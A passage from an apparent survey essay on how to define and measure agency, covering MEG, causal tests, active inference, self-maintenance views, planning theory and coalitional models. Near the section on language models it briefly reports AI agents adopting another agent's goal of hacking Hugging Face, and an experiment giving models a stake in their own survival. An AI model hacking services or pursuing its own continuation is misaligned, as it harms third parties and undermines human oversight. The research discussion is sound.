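| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Making the goal easier generally lowered the score for the real reward, because more decision rules do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agents still headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal explained better than the real one. When the goal region was a single square, the score for an unknown goal came out lower than the score for the real reward. This can happen because the search for the best utility function trains a neural network that may miss it, so the method guarantees only a lower bound.

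In the other experiment, the agents took random actions some of the time. At an error rate of 10 per cent, MEG for the real reward was 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal agent, while MEG for an unknown goal was 26.1. At an error rate of 90 per cent, both scores were below 0.1. The steep initial fall is probably due to where the mistakes happened. Under MEG's family of decision rules, serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones, but these agents were as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else. MEG generally allows for incompetence, but it may give too low a score to agents whose mistakes do not depend on how serious the consequences are.

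### Changing the effects of actions

Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a clockwork mouse always turns right. Its MEG is 0.69, as high as that of a mouse that looks for the cheese. If we instead put the cheese on each side half the time, the clockwork mouse's MEG falls to zero.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would adapt its decision rule if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

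"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that stands on ice between two squares. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four, it would do better to choose left. With the original ice, it should also choose left if the cheese were usually there. A mouse that learns to make these changes passes the test for agency. The experimenter must change the ice or the cheese over many trials so that the mouse has a chance to learn.

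Further changes to the experiment can separate what an agent wants from its means of getting it. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it goes. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that uses the results of many experiments to identify the decisions, the goals and which agent each belongs to.

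A thermostat by itself fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. A program that learned by trial and error may also need retraining before it adapts. In that case, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program. This conflicts with the intentional stance, which treats a finished game-playing program as one of the clearest examples of an agent. A language model is a harder case, because it may respond to a description of the change even after its training has stopped.

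Kenton and colleagues make two objections to Orseau and colleagues. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that adding a goal cannot simplify it. Second, a record of what a system actually did is not enough to tell an agent from something that gets the right result by accident, like the rock in the pipe.

Their test can also reveal goals that might not be apparent from a model of the system. Other researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, arguing that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model comes from. If it comes from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system recommends.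 By their definition, the system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

The causal test has weaknesses too. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse can pass or fail depending on whether the researcher labels certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning the settings that determine how other variables behave. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer. The proof that the algorithm correctly identifies agents assumes that every agent makes the best choice after every change, which bounded agents often don't. When that assumption fails, the algorithm can still detect an imperfect agent that responds to some of the changes, but it may also report agents that aren't there.

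The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward for each. If the researcher models both parts, the algorithm finds two agents, because the actor uses the critic's predictions to choose actions while the critic tries to predict accurately. A less detailed model of the same system contains one agent. In another example, a person and a robot assistant share a utility function, and the algorithm wrongly treats them as a single agent.

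We could combine MEG with the causal test by calculating MEG in altered environments, as we did with the clockwork mouse. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this as a way to separate real goals from ones that fit the behaviour only by coincidence, but leave it to future work.

### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead of asking how well a goal predicts its behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters and has to infer it from what it observes. Biehl and Virgo consider a machine whose internal state changes in response to inputs and determines its output. An observer who knows how it works tries to interpret each state as a set of beliefs about a hidden world. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

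- When an input arrives, the machine must move to a state whose beliefs follow from the previous ones by Bayes' rule.
- In every state, the output must be the best action for some fixed goal, given those beliefs.

If both hold, Biehl and Virgo call the machine, together with this interpretation, an agent.

Suppose a robot mouse counts how often it smells food on the left and subtracts how often it smells food on the right. At each step it moves towards the side that is ahead. We can interpret a count of k as the belief that the odds are 2ᵏ to 1 that the food is on the left, if we suppose that each smell is correct two times out of three. One more smell on the left raises the count by one, which doubles the odds, as Bayes' rule requires. If its goal is to move towards the food as often as possible, the robot always makes the best move given its beliefs.

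The food does not have to exist. The conditions concern whether the robot's beliefs are consistent, so it can be an agent even if it is completely wrong about its surroundings, unlike the football fan under MEG. But a small memory can easily break the interpretation. If the counter stops at 3, another smell on the left should raise the odds from 8:1 to 16:1, but the state doesn't change. Some other interpretation might still fit. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they require exact Bayesian updating and leave out approximate methods, which most bounded agents would have to use.

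### Goals that fit any behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers only a system's outward behaviour and asks which beliefs and goals would make it optimal. The triviality problem arises here too, because the paper proves that any behaviour without randomness is the only optimal behaviour for some goal in some imaginary environment. The lectern's stillness, for example, is optimal if we attribute to it the belief that moving even an inch would make its goal impossible to achieve.

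McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to any attempt to recognise agents by behaviour alone, including Orseau and colleagues' attempt. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they discount such contrived goals, either by giving simpler goals more weight or by considering only a few goals. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework does not yet show which interpretations are more useful, and suspect that the answer may lie in bounded rationality.

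They make a start by asking which behaviour is best among those available to an agent with limited abilities. One of their examples is a version of the well-known absent-minded driver problem. In its simple form, a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home, but she cannot remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she leaves at the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. The best she can do is toss a coin at each exit, which gets her home one time in four. An observer using the intentional stance could explain her coin-tossing by her goal and her poor memory. But her MEG is zero, the same as that of a driver who doesn't care where she ends up.

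## Agency as self-maintenance

An observer can attribute many different goals to the same behaviour, so Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), look for goals that belong to the system itself. They define an agent as a system that keeps itself going, partly by regulating how it interacts with its surroundings, even if it does so badly.

### The three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues require three things of an agent:

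- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of its interaction with the environment, at least some of the time.
- Normativity: the system regulates the interaction according to its own norms, so it can succeed or fail.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes that sustain one another. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. This definition avoids relying on an observer to mark off the agent, in the way that a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent needed such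 an observer, that observer would need another observer, and so on.

Asymmetry is harder to define. One could require an agent to supply the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. One could instead look for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move almost identically after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the agent sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction:

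dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. In the third, the system changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited period T. The diver's muscles change p when they push her off the rock, and gravity then makes her fall.

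Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Drives the interaction? | Follows its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
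| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each verdict applies to one interaction, so the person with the tremor is an agent when she reaches for a cup, and the kitten is an agent when it crawls towards its mother.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains why a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient qualifies as an agent. Its metabolism produces its membrane and its other parts, which makes it an individual. What that metabolism needs makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals bad. It also changes its own situation by swimming. It can detect whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling, but not where it is, and it changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. Suppose it is in a narrow tube and repeatedly picks a direction at random, then swims for an average of two seconds if the sugar is increasing and one second if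 it is decreasing. It spends a third of its time going the wrong way but still moves towards the sugar at an average of a third of its swimming speed.

Under the intentional stance, this bacterium might be a borderline case of agency, like the thermostat, because one simple mechanism explains its swimming. Barandiaran and colleagues consider it a clear case because the swimming helps to maintain the bacterium itself.

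The norms can extend beyond biological survival, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow habits and social practices to form self-sustaining networks too. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a runner goes running in the rain because of that identity, and running helps maintain it. This extension lets the theory cover people who risk their lives for a cause, but makes it less precise, because it is much harder to say what would destroy an identity than what would kill a cell.

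Barandiaran and colleagues also acknowledge that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as an ordinary variable, and they leave open whether a reflex counts as an action. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a system has agency always depends on a chosen frame of reference.

### Active inference

The mathematical theory closest to this view is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it has to avoid observations that are surprising for a creature of its kind. The surprise of an observation x is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the organism's model of the world assigned to x in advance.

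Instead of updating its beliefs exactly, a bounded agent can choose the belief q that minimises the variational free energy:

F(q, x) = Σ q(z)[log q(z) − log p(x, z)] = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x).

Here z is a state of the world that the agent cannot observe directly, q(z) is the probability the agent now gives it, and p(x, z) is the model's advance probability of z and x occurring together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) measures how far q is from the exact answer from Bayes' rule. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

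Suppose an animal thinks food is equally likely to be ahead or behind. A smell will grow stronger with probability 0.8 if the food is ahead and 0.2 if it is behind. The smell grows stronger, which has a surprise of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the animal keeps the probability that the food is ahead at 0.5, its free energy is 0.92. If it raises that probability to 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires, its free energy falls to 0.69. An animal that could represent only the probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 would choose 0.9, with a free energy of 0.73.

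When the agent chooses actions, its goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it prefers, takes the place of a utility function. Levine writes the expected free energy of a decision rule π as

EFE(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ),

where the sums run over time. The first term is how surprising the agent's future observations would be if g were its prediction. The second is the amount of information it expects those observations to give about the hidden state. The agent chooses a rule for which the total is low.

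If we set u = Σ log g(xₜ), minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected utility. We can also convert any bounded utility function over observations into a goal distribution, with each extra unit of utility making an observation about 2.7 times as probable under g. Expected-utility theory has no equivalent of the second term, which makes an active-inference agent value information directly. An expected-utility maximiser values information only if it leads to better outcomes later.

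A simulated maze in *Active Inference* illustrates the difference. One arm contains cheese, the other gives an electric shock, and a cue elsewhere shows which is which. An agent that enters either arm gets stuck there. Suppose g gives probabilities of 0.5 to cheese, 0.1 to a shock and 0.2 to each of the cue's two possible signals. Measured in bits, the first term is 2.16 for entering an arm and 2.32 for visiting the cue. An agent that looked only one step ahead and ignored the value of information would therefore enter an arm. But the cue provides one bit of information, while in this model an arm provides none, so the expected free energy is 1.32 for visiting the cue and still 2.16 for entering an arm. An expected-utility maximiser would also start with the cue if it planned two steps ahead. As Levine points out, valuing information directly is a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

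Critics object that this mathematics can describe almost anything. If g is concentrated at the bottom of a bowl, a ball resting there is where it "prefers" to be. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that free-energy theories make agency universal and cannot by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries. It instead proposes a model based on how a cell fabricates and assembles its parts. *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* (Baltieri and Suzuki, 2025) examined several theories, including the free energy principle behind active inference, against the three conditions for agency. According to a later paper by Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, it found that none met all three.

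The objection is strong, because active inference has the same triviality problem as expected-utility theory if we can choose g freely. The equations describe how a system pursues its norms, but they don't explain what makes those norms its own, since they work equally well whether g comes from an animal's need for warmth or from an engineer's choice.

### Why language models might not qualify

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. A language model does not produce or maintain itself, since people and other machines do that for it. It is also not obvious whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is running.

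They also argue that the model lacks norms of its own, because engineers choose the error function that shapes it and its continued existence does not depend on what it does. They add that a chatbot can often identify a mistake when asked about it, but does not do so unprompted. This evidence is out of date, because models that reason at length before answering now often correct themselves without being asked.

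In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) usefully distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success are its own. They answer no to both for language models. The first answer is now hard to defend because models can correct their own work. Self-correction does not undermine the second answer, since a model may be checking its work against standards that came from its training.

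Barandiaran and Almendros find that a language model only partly fails the asymmetry condition. A prompt starts the model, but the model's output then becomes part of its input, and memory and tools give it more influence over what happens next. The prompt need not come from a person. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent supplied the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and hundreds of other AI agents adopted it.

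*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tried to give language models a stake in their own survival. Six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Every call to a model used up money, and an agent that ran out would "die". The agents wrote essays, composed music and set up ways to verify one another's identity. But none earned enough to keep going before using up its starting balance of $600, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first income an agent earned was $5, from a stranger who bought its book of essays, which was enough to pay for eight hours of running.

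Masumori and colleagues observed that a model good at solving problems people give it is much worse at finding and solving the problems that matter for its own survival. This fits the distinction between carrying out tasks and maintaining oneself, though the agents also had few legitimate ways to earn money online. The agents' apparent concern for survival is weaker evidence, because the researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life". The researchers also invented the rule that running out of money meant death, whereas a starving bacterium breaks down without anyone making a rule.

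### Measuring agency without self-maintenance

*Active Inference* proposes a more permissive test, which does not require a system to maintain itself. Besides requiring actions to be rational and intentional, it requires that an observer be able to trace them back to the system's beliefs and preferences. Researchers would build active-inference models of an AI system's behaviour and see which settings reproduce it, much as psychiatrists use such models to study symptoms. The proposed measure of agency is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next:

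empowerment = max I(A; O),

where A is the action, O is the next observation, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random.

In the maze, the agent has three actions but starts with an empowerment of only 1 bit, because it cannot yet predict any difference between going left and going right. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. In an arm of the maze, nothing it does makes any difference, so its empowerment is zero. *Active Inference* argues that only physical constraints can effectively control an agent with zero empowerment, while controlling a highly empowered agent requires influencing its preferences.

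However, the same agent's empowerment can fall from 1 bit to zero in a single move, so the measure seems to describe the agent's situation more than what kind of system it is. The result also depends on which observations count. In a standard version of the maze with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. The paper demonstrates the method in a tiny simulated maze and does not apply it to a language model. Even if the method worked on one, Barandiaran and Almendros could accept the resulting profile and still ask whose preferences the method had found.

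### Self-determining agency

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) try to describe how a system could set its own goals. They want to distinguish an act, which an agent starts, from something that merely happens inside it. Their model has a lower level of physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections between neurons, and a higher level of functions that those quantities determine.

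Suppose one function multiplies a number by m and another adds a, where m and a are lower-level quantities. A separate sequence of symbols specifies an equation the functions should satisfy, for example that applying them in either order gives the same result. If m = 2 and a = 3, adding first turns 1 into 8 and multiplying first turns it into 5, so the error is 3. A feedback process then adjusts m or a until the error disappears, perhaps by reducing a to zero. If the sequence changes to specify a different equation, the system starts adjusting again to satisfy the new one.

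If the equation never changed, the lower level would determine everything, and the higher level would have no influence of its own. Ohmura and colleagues therefore give the sequence c its own law,

c(T + 1), w(T + 1) = P(c(T), w(T)),

where w stands for other influences on the sequence. They identify P with the "I" that starts an action. They claim that this adds a causal mechanism that the intentional stance leaves out, without breaking any physical law.

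But a real machine has to store the sequence somewhere. If we include that memory in the lower level, a single set of physical laws seems to describe the whole system again. The model may also be too broad, because a heating controller that switches targets on a timetable appears to have the same two-level structure, and nobody would call the timetable an "I".

Ohmura and colleagues argue that their model meets all three conditions, but they reinterpret individuality as having an internal source of action and set aside how a system produces its own boundary. They also admit that it is not yet clear how a system determines "meaningful" goals. Their model explains how a goal could change from within, but not why the new goal would matter to the system.

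### Goals from inside and outside

The self-maintenance view's main strength is that it explains why goals matter. Bounded optimality takes the utility function from a designer, and MEG tests goals that an observer proposes. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain why sugar is good for a bacterium without referring to a designer or an observer. The view also limits the triviality problem, because a goal must be connected to what keeps the system going.

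The explanation works less well for detailed choices. The need to survive rules out some options but does not fully rank the rest, so it does not settle which offer the man with two job offers should take. His identities as a son and as a professional may both sustain themselves through what he does, and they may conflict. The theory therefore allows for incomplete preferences but gives little help in predicting what he will choose.

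A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If an action must help maintain the agent, either the sting is not the bee's action or the agent is the colony. Barandiaran and colleagues leave collective agency for later work.

The definition also excludes systems that people have good practical reasons to call agents. A program that can spend a day fixing software, change its plan when something fails and finish the job is pursuing a goal competently, even if its user chose the goal. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency.

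Defenders can reply that this does not belittle such systems. Barandiaran and Almendros call language models automata, which can carry out complicated operations without supervision but cannot define their own identity or norms. They also warn against dismissing the models' abilities and their effects on society. Barandiaran and colleagues offer a definition of minimal agency, which they do not expect to fit every legitimate use of the word. They also do not restrict agency to living things. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) proposes engineering "precariousness" into artificial systems, so that their continued existence depends on what they do.

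The reply is reasonable if the question is what makes a goal an agent's own. It is less helpful for predicting or restraining a system, since an assigned goal can guide behaviour as effectively as one the system generates itself.

The two kinds of goal are also hard to separate sharply. People get many of their norms from parents and society. Barandiaran and colleagues count such norms as a person's own if she has internalised them and success or failure affects her in some way. Training does something similar to a language model, because its errors change the network that will produce its next answers. After training, the network usually stays fixed, so failures no longer change it. An AI system that kept learning from its failures would be harder to exclude on this ground, though it would still have to maintain itself to count as an agent.

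## Agency through plans and through parts that bargain

A man who cannot rank two job offers can still accept one and build his life around it. Some theorists think commitments like this make someone an agent, because they coordinate a person's actions over time. Others describe the man as a coalition, with one part that cares about his family and another that cares about his career. Neither view requires a single ranking of outcomes.

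### Plans as a way to save thought

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that guide a person's later reasoning. Unlike a desire, an intention commits her to doing something. She can want to spend the evening both at home and at the theatre, but she can't sensibly intend to do both.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain why agents with limited time need plans. Working out the best option takes time, and the world may change meanwhile in ways that make the answer useless. Plans reduce the amount of thinking an agent has to do, but only if they have certain features:

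- They are partial. A woman can decide to buy a book today without deciding which route to take or which card to use. She cannot foresee everything, so planning every detail far ahead would often be a waste of time.
- They are consistent with one another and with her beliefs. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to pay for the book in cash, though she can still plan to buy it.
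- She fills in the details in time to carry them out. Once she has decided to read the book today, she has to work out how to get it.
- They are stable, meaning that she does not keep reconsidering them. If she did, they would save her no thought.

Suppose someone has five free hours this afternoon and could spend each on any of eight activities. That gives 8⁵ = 32,768 possible afternoons. If she has already planned two of the hours, only 8³ = 512 remain. When a friend suggests a film that clashes with her plans, she can turn it down without comparing it with them.

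Bratman and colleagues turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It stores beliefs, desires, the plans it has adopted and a library of recipes for achieving things. It then reasons as follows:

1. One component proposes ways to fill in existing plans, while another looks for new opportunities and threats.
2. A compatibility filter removes any option that conflicts with existing plans.
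3. A "filter override" rescues some of the conflicting options and reopens the part of the plan that they conflict with.
4. The agent weighs the remaining options against one another and adds the winner to its plans.

The filter has to take much less computation than the weighing in the last step, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues left open which options should trigger the override.

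### When to think again

Their example of the difficulty is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen and brings a replacement tube. If she finds that someone has turned the contrast down, she is right to reconsider her plan. If she finds that the old tube is repairable, she may spend so long comparing repair with replacement that she would have done better to replace it, even if repair turns out to be slightly better. If a spare tube on site is slightly better than hers, she may be right to ignore it for the same reason.

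No override can get every case right. If Rosie could tell exactly, and with little computation, when thinking again would lead to a worthwhile change, she could change her plan at once without thinking again. The designer can only look for an override that, much like a bounded-optimal program, works well on average.

Cariani reviews experiments in Tileworld in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. Tileworld is a simulated grid where a robot earns points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. In the first version, by Pollack and Ringuette, the robot reconsidered its target if a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than its current target. Kinny and Georgeff later compared robots that reconsidered at fixed intervals. Robots that kept their target until they had filled the hole did best when the world changed slowly, while those that reconsidered at every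 step did best when it changed very fast.

Points are easy to compare, but most choices aren't scored in points. Comparing how desirable two options are overall takes nearly as much work as deliberating about them. Cariani therefore proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can check with almost no effort. If the man has accepted the job near his parents, he might think again when a recruiter offers him another job that pays £20,000 more, since salaries are easy to compare even if the jobs are not.

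A stable plan would also protect him from the recruiter's money pump, because it filters out the first swap. He would only have to remember his decision, whereas Thornley's rule requires him to remember what he has turned down. The drawback is that he will also ignore the first swap when it would have led to a raise.

### Following a plan one would now reject

A woman plans on Sunday to run at six on Monday morning. When the alarm rings, she would choose to stay in bed if she reconsidered. Hinchman (2017) finds it hard to see how her plan could still make running rational, since one would expect her view at the time of acting to decide what is rational. This objection is called "rule-worship", after a common criticism of utilitarians who would follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good.

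Bratman replies by assessing her habits instead of the single decision. Getting up without reopening the question is rational if it comes from habits of reconsideration that are reasonable for her to have, judged broadly by their consequences. Someone who reopened every plan when the alarm rang would rarely carry any out.

In a 1992 paper, *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman limits how far this defence applies to reflective people. Good habits can justify a person in not reconsidering her plan to go for a run, but they cannot justify going once she has reconsidered and concluded that staying in bed is better. He suggests that someone designing an artificial planner may not need this restriction, because the designer can judge the whole design by its results.

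The restriction answers the charge of rule-worship, but it also lets her escape any plan by reflecting at the wrong moment. Hinchman criticises Bratman's account and proposes that forming an intention involves expecting one's later self to be "swept along" by a story about who one is. This could explain why people who think of themselves as runners get out of bed to run. But a story can just as easily keep someone following a bad plan, so we still need a way to tell which plans are worth keeping.

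Some philosophers also argue that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this matters little for designing an agent, as long as its plans do a different job from its other desires. It matters more for a definition of agency, because if plans count only for the job they do, other mechanisms might do that job too.

### Agents without an ideal

In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) treats Bratman's planner as one kind of agent among many. He objects to the common practice in philosophy of describing an ideal agent and then treating real agents as defective versions of it.

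Millgram starts from what he calls determination. If someone kicks a ball across a car park towards her car, the wind may blow it off course or a child may pick it up, but if she walks to the car, she goes round the children and gets there anyway. The obstacles can also be good reasons to do something else. A friend of his has decided to keep a day a week for gardening and running, but every week she has convincing reasons to work instead, such as an injured colleague whose class needs a teacher. Part of her agency lies in not letting these reasons override her decision.

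He says an agent pursues a "mission" rather than a goal, because staying on course can require changing one's goals. A politician who serves her constituents for thirty years may replace most of her aims in that time, and her service is never complete.

What keeps an agent on course in one place may throw it off in another. Good health helps the hero of an adventure film, but in wartime the army conscripts the healthy, while the sick carry on with their lives. Millgram thinks the same is true of the basic designs an agent can have:

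| What drives the agent | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | where the things it wants still exist | a social climber after a revolution has abolished the nobility |
| Plans | where other people and institutions are predictable | someone so poor that small unexpected bills keep upsetting every plan |
| Feedback from what feels good or bad | where old goals have become irrelevant and it needs new ones | an addictive drug that acts directly on the feeling |

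The point about poverty comes from the philosopher Candace Vogler. It limits Bratman's argument, because planning may help people with the least time and money the least.

Millgram concludes that we don't have a coherent idea of an ideal agent, one that could stay on course anywhere. He compares an agent that switches designs whenever its surroundings change to the hero of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in wherever he goes. In a hostile society Zelig would have to conform out of fear, and on an early kibbutz out of enthusiasm for its ideals. If all his motives have changed, it is unclear why we should say that he is still on the same mission. Millgram recommends studying bounded agents one type at a time, as botanists and zoologists once studied plants and animals.

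A decision theorist could reply that the agent's utility function stays the same while its methods change. This works for a mail sorter, because its designer supplies the utility function, which makes the best program for its machine a clear ideal. Millgram answers that hardly any real person meets the conditions for having a utility function, so people generally have nothing that must stay the same while their methods change.

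Millgram's own account gives no test for agency, and he says he is not defining it. A river also gets round obstacles on its way to the sea. He can exclude the river by requiring an agent to have a stake in its mission, but what counts as a stake depends on the agent's design, so we would need to know that something is an agent before we could apply the requirement.

### A committee with vetoes

We can also ask how a person with conflicting aims manages to act at all. *Why Not Subagents* recounts and then criticises John Wentworth's model of an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and the power to veto any change.

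The part of the man that cares about family would veto leaving the job near his parents for the one abroad, and the part that cares about his career would veto moving back, so he keeps whichever job he has. Wentworth also argued the converse, that if an agent's preferences contain no cycles and it keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference, some committee of this kind would behave the same way, at least when there are finitely many options.

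His main example was a financial market. The market will pay more for tea than for coffee if tea drinkers hold most of the money, and more for coffee if coffee drinkers do. Its behaviour therefore depends on who became rich earlier. The market cannot prefer one distribution of wealth to the other, because whoever stood to lose would refuse the change.

The model shows that a committee could produce the man's behaviour, but not that his mind contains one. He might instead stay where he is because he hasn't had time to compare the jobs.

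### Why not add up the utilities?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that conflict between parts is central to agency. In *Coalitional agency*, he starts from the fact that agents revise their goals as they learn. For example, a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven might learn that there are no souls. The believer could then drop the goal or turn it into something related, such as avoiding torture while alive. Ngo suggests treating each goal as a subagent that protects its own interests and bargains over such changes. He admits that this attributes a surprising amount of awareness to goals and is less plausible for simpler ones.

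The standard way to combine several expected-utility maximisers into one is to take a weighted sum of their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved that this is the only way under certain assumptions. Ngo considers it too inflexible. If Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and their utility is proportional to that amount, the weighted sum is either highest when one of them gets all the cake or the same for every division, so it never ranks a fair division above all others.

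The man's case shows the difference in numbers. Suppose he finds a third job, based near his parents but with long periods abroad. The two parts score the jobs as follows:

| Job | Family | Career |
|---|---|---|
| A: near his parents | 10 | 6 |
| B: abroad | 4 | 12 |
| C: some of each | 6 | 8 |

If the parts can't agree, he stays in his present job, which scores 4 for family and 6 for career. Let w be the weight on family and 1 − w the weight on career. The weighted sums are

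A: 6 + 4w

B: 12 − 8w

C: 8 − 2w.

A beats C if w is more than 1/3, and B beats C if w is less than 2/3. At least one of them beats C whatever the weight, so no weighted sum chooses C.

Bargaining between the parts can lead to C. In John Nash's solution, the parties choose the option with the highest product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. A gives gains of 6 and 0, B gives 0 and 6, and C gives 2 and 2. The products are 0, 0 and 4, so the parts agree on C. Unlike the result of a weighted sum, this result does not depend on how we compare a point of family with a point of career, because doubling all the family scores doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

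The parts could do better by tossing a fair coin between A and B. On average this gives 7 for family and 9 for career, so each part gains 3, and the product of their gains is 9. The man would therefore prefer the coin toss to either job. An expected-utility maximiser can never have this preference, because it values a fair coin toss at the average of the two outcomes, which can't exceed the value of the better one. His preference violates the independence axiom, which Ngo is willing to give up.

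But if the coin lands on the job abroad, the family part has gained nothing and has every reason to go back on the deal. If both parts expect this, they may prefer C, which is worse on average but gives each of them something to lose by breaking the deal.

This resembles the puzzle about the runner, who also has to honour an agreement that no longer looks attractive. Ngo acknowledges that nothing outside the agent enforces such deals. He hopes that self-trust might enforce them, since someone who breaks her past self's commitments has little reason to expect her future self to keep the ones she makes now. Whether many kinds of agent would reason this way is an open question in his research programme.

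### Markets, auctions and votes

Adding up utilities also rewards lying. With equal weights, A and B tie at 8, so the family part could get A chosen by reporting a score of 11 for it instead of 10. Ngo therefore looks for procedures in which each part does best by following the rules. The simplest example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Such a procedure also works in situations that nobody foresaw when they agreed to it, whereas a deal about outcomes has to cover every situation in advance.

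He suggests a different procedure for each task an agent has to perform:

- For beliefs, the parts could trade in a prediction market, as in logical induction. A part that knows about one subject can earn influence there and stay out of other trades.
- For choosing a plan, they could hold an auction like the one that Oesterheld and colleagues designed, which makes it costly to promise too much. The winner controls the whole plan, which matters because half of one plan and half of another may be useless.
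- For values, they could vote. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

A random ballot encourages compromise. If the man's two parts have equal votes and each votes for its favourite job, the result is the coin toss, which scores 7 for family and 9 for career. If job C scored 8 and 10 instead of 6 and 8, both parts would gain by switching their votes to it. But a part might start with an extreme demand to win concessions, and Ngo acknowledges that random ballots do not prevent this.

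Markets and auctions need a later result to settle the bets, such as a reward or the proof of a theorem. Values have no such result, so Ngo uses voting for them instead. Without one, an agent would also have more trouble discovering its mistakes at this stage than at any other.

### Parts and wholes of the same kind

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit (2024) asks for a theory in which the parts and the whole are the same kind of mathematical object, so that a company, its departments and its employees all count as agents in the same sense. A voting procedure would not qualify as an account of a composite agent by this standard, because it has no beliefs or goals of its own. A theory that combines agents into something that is not an agent, such as a contract, cannot be applied again at the next level up.

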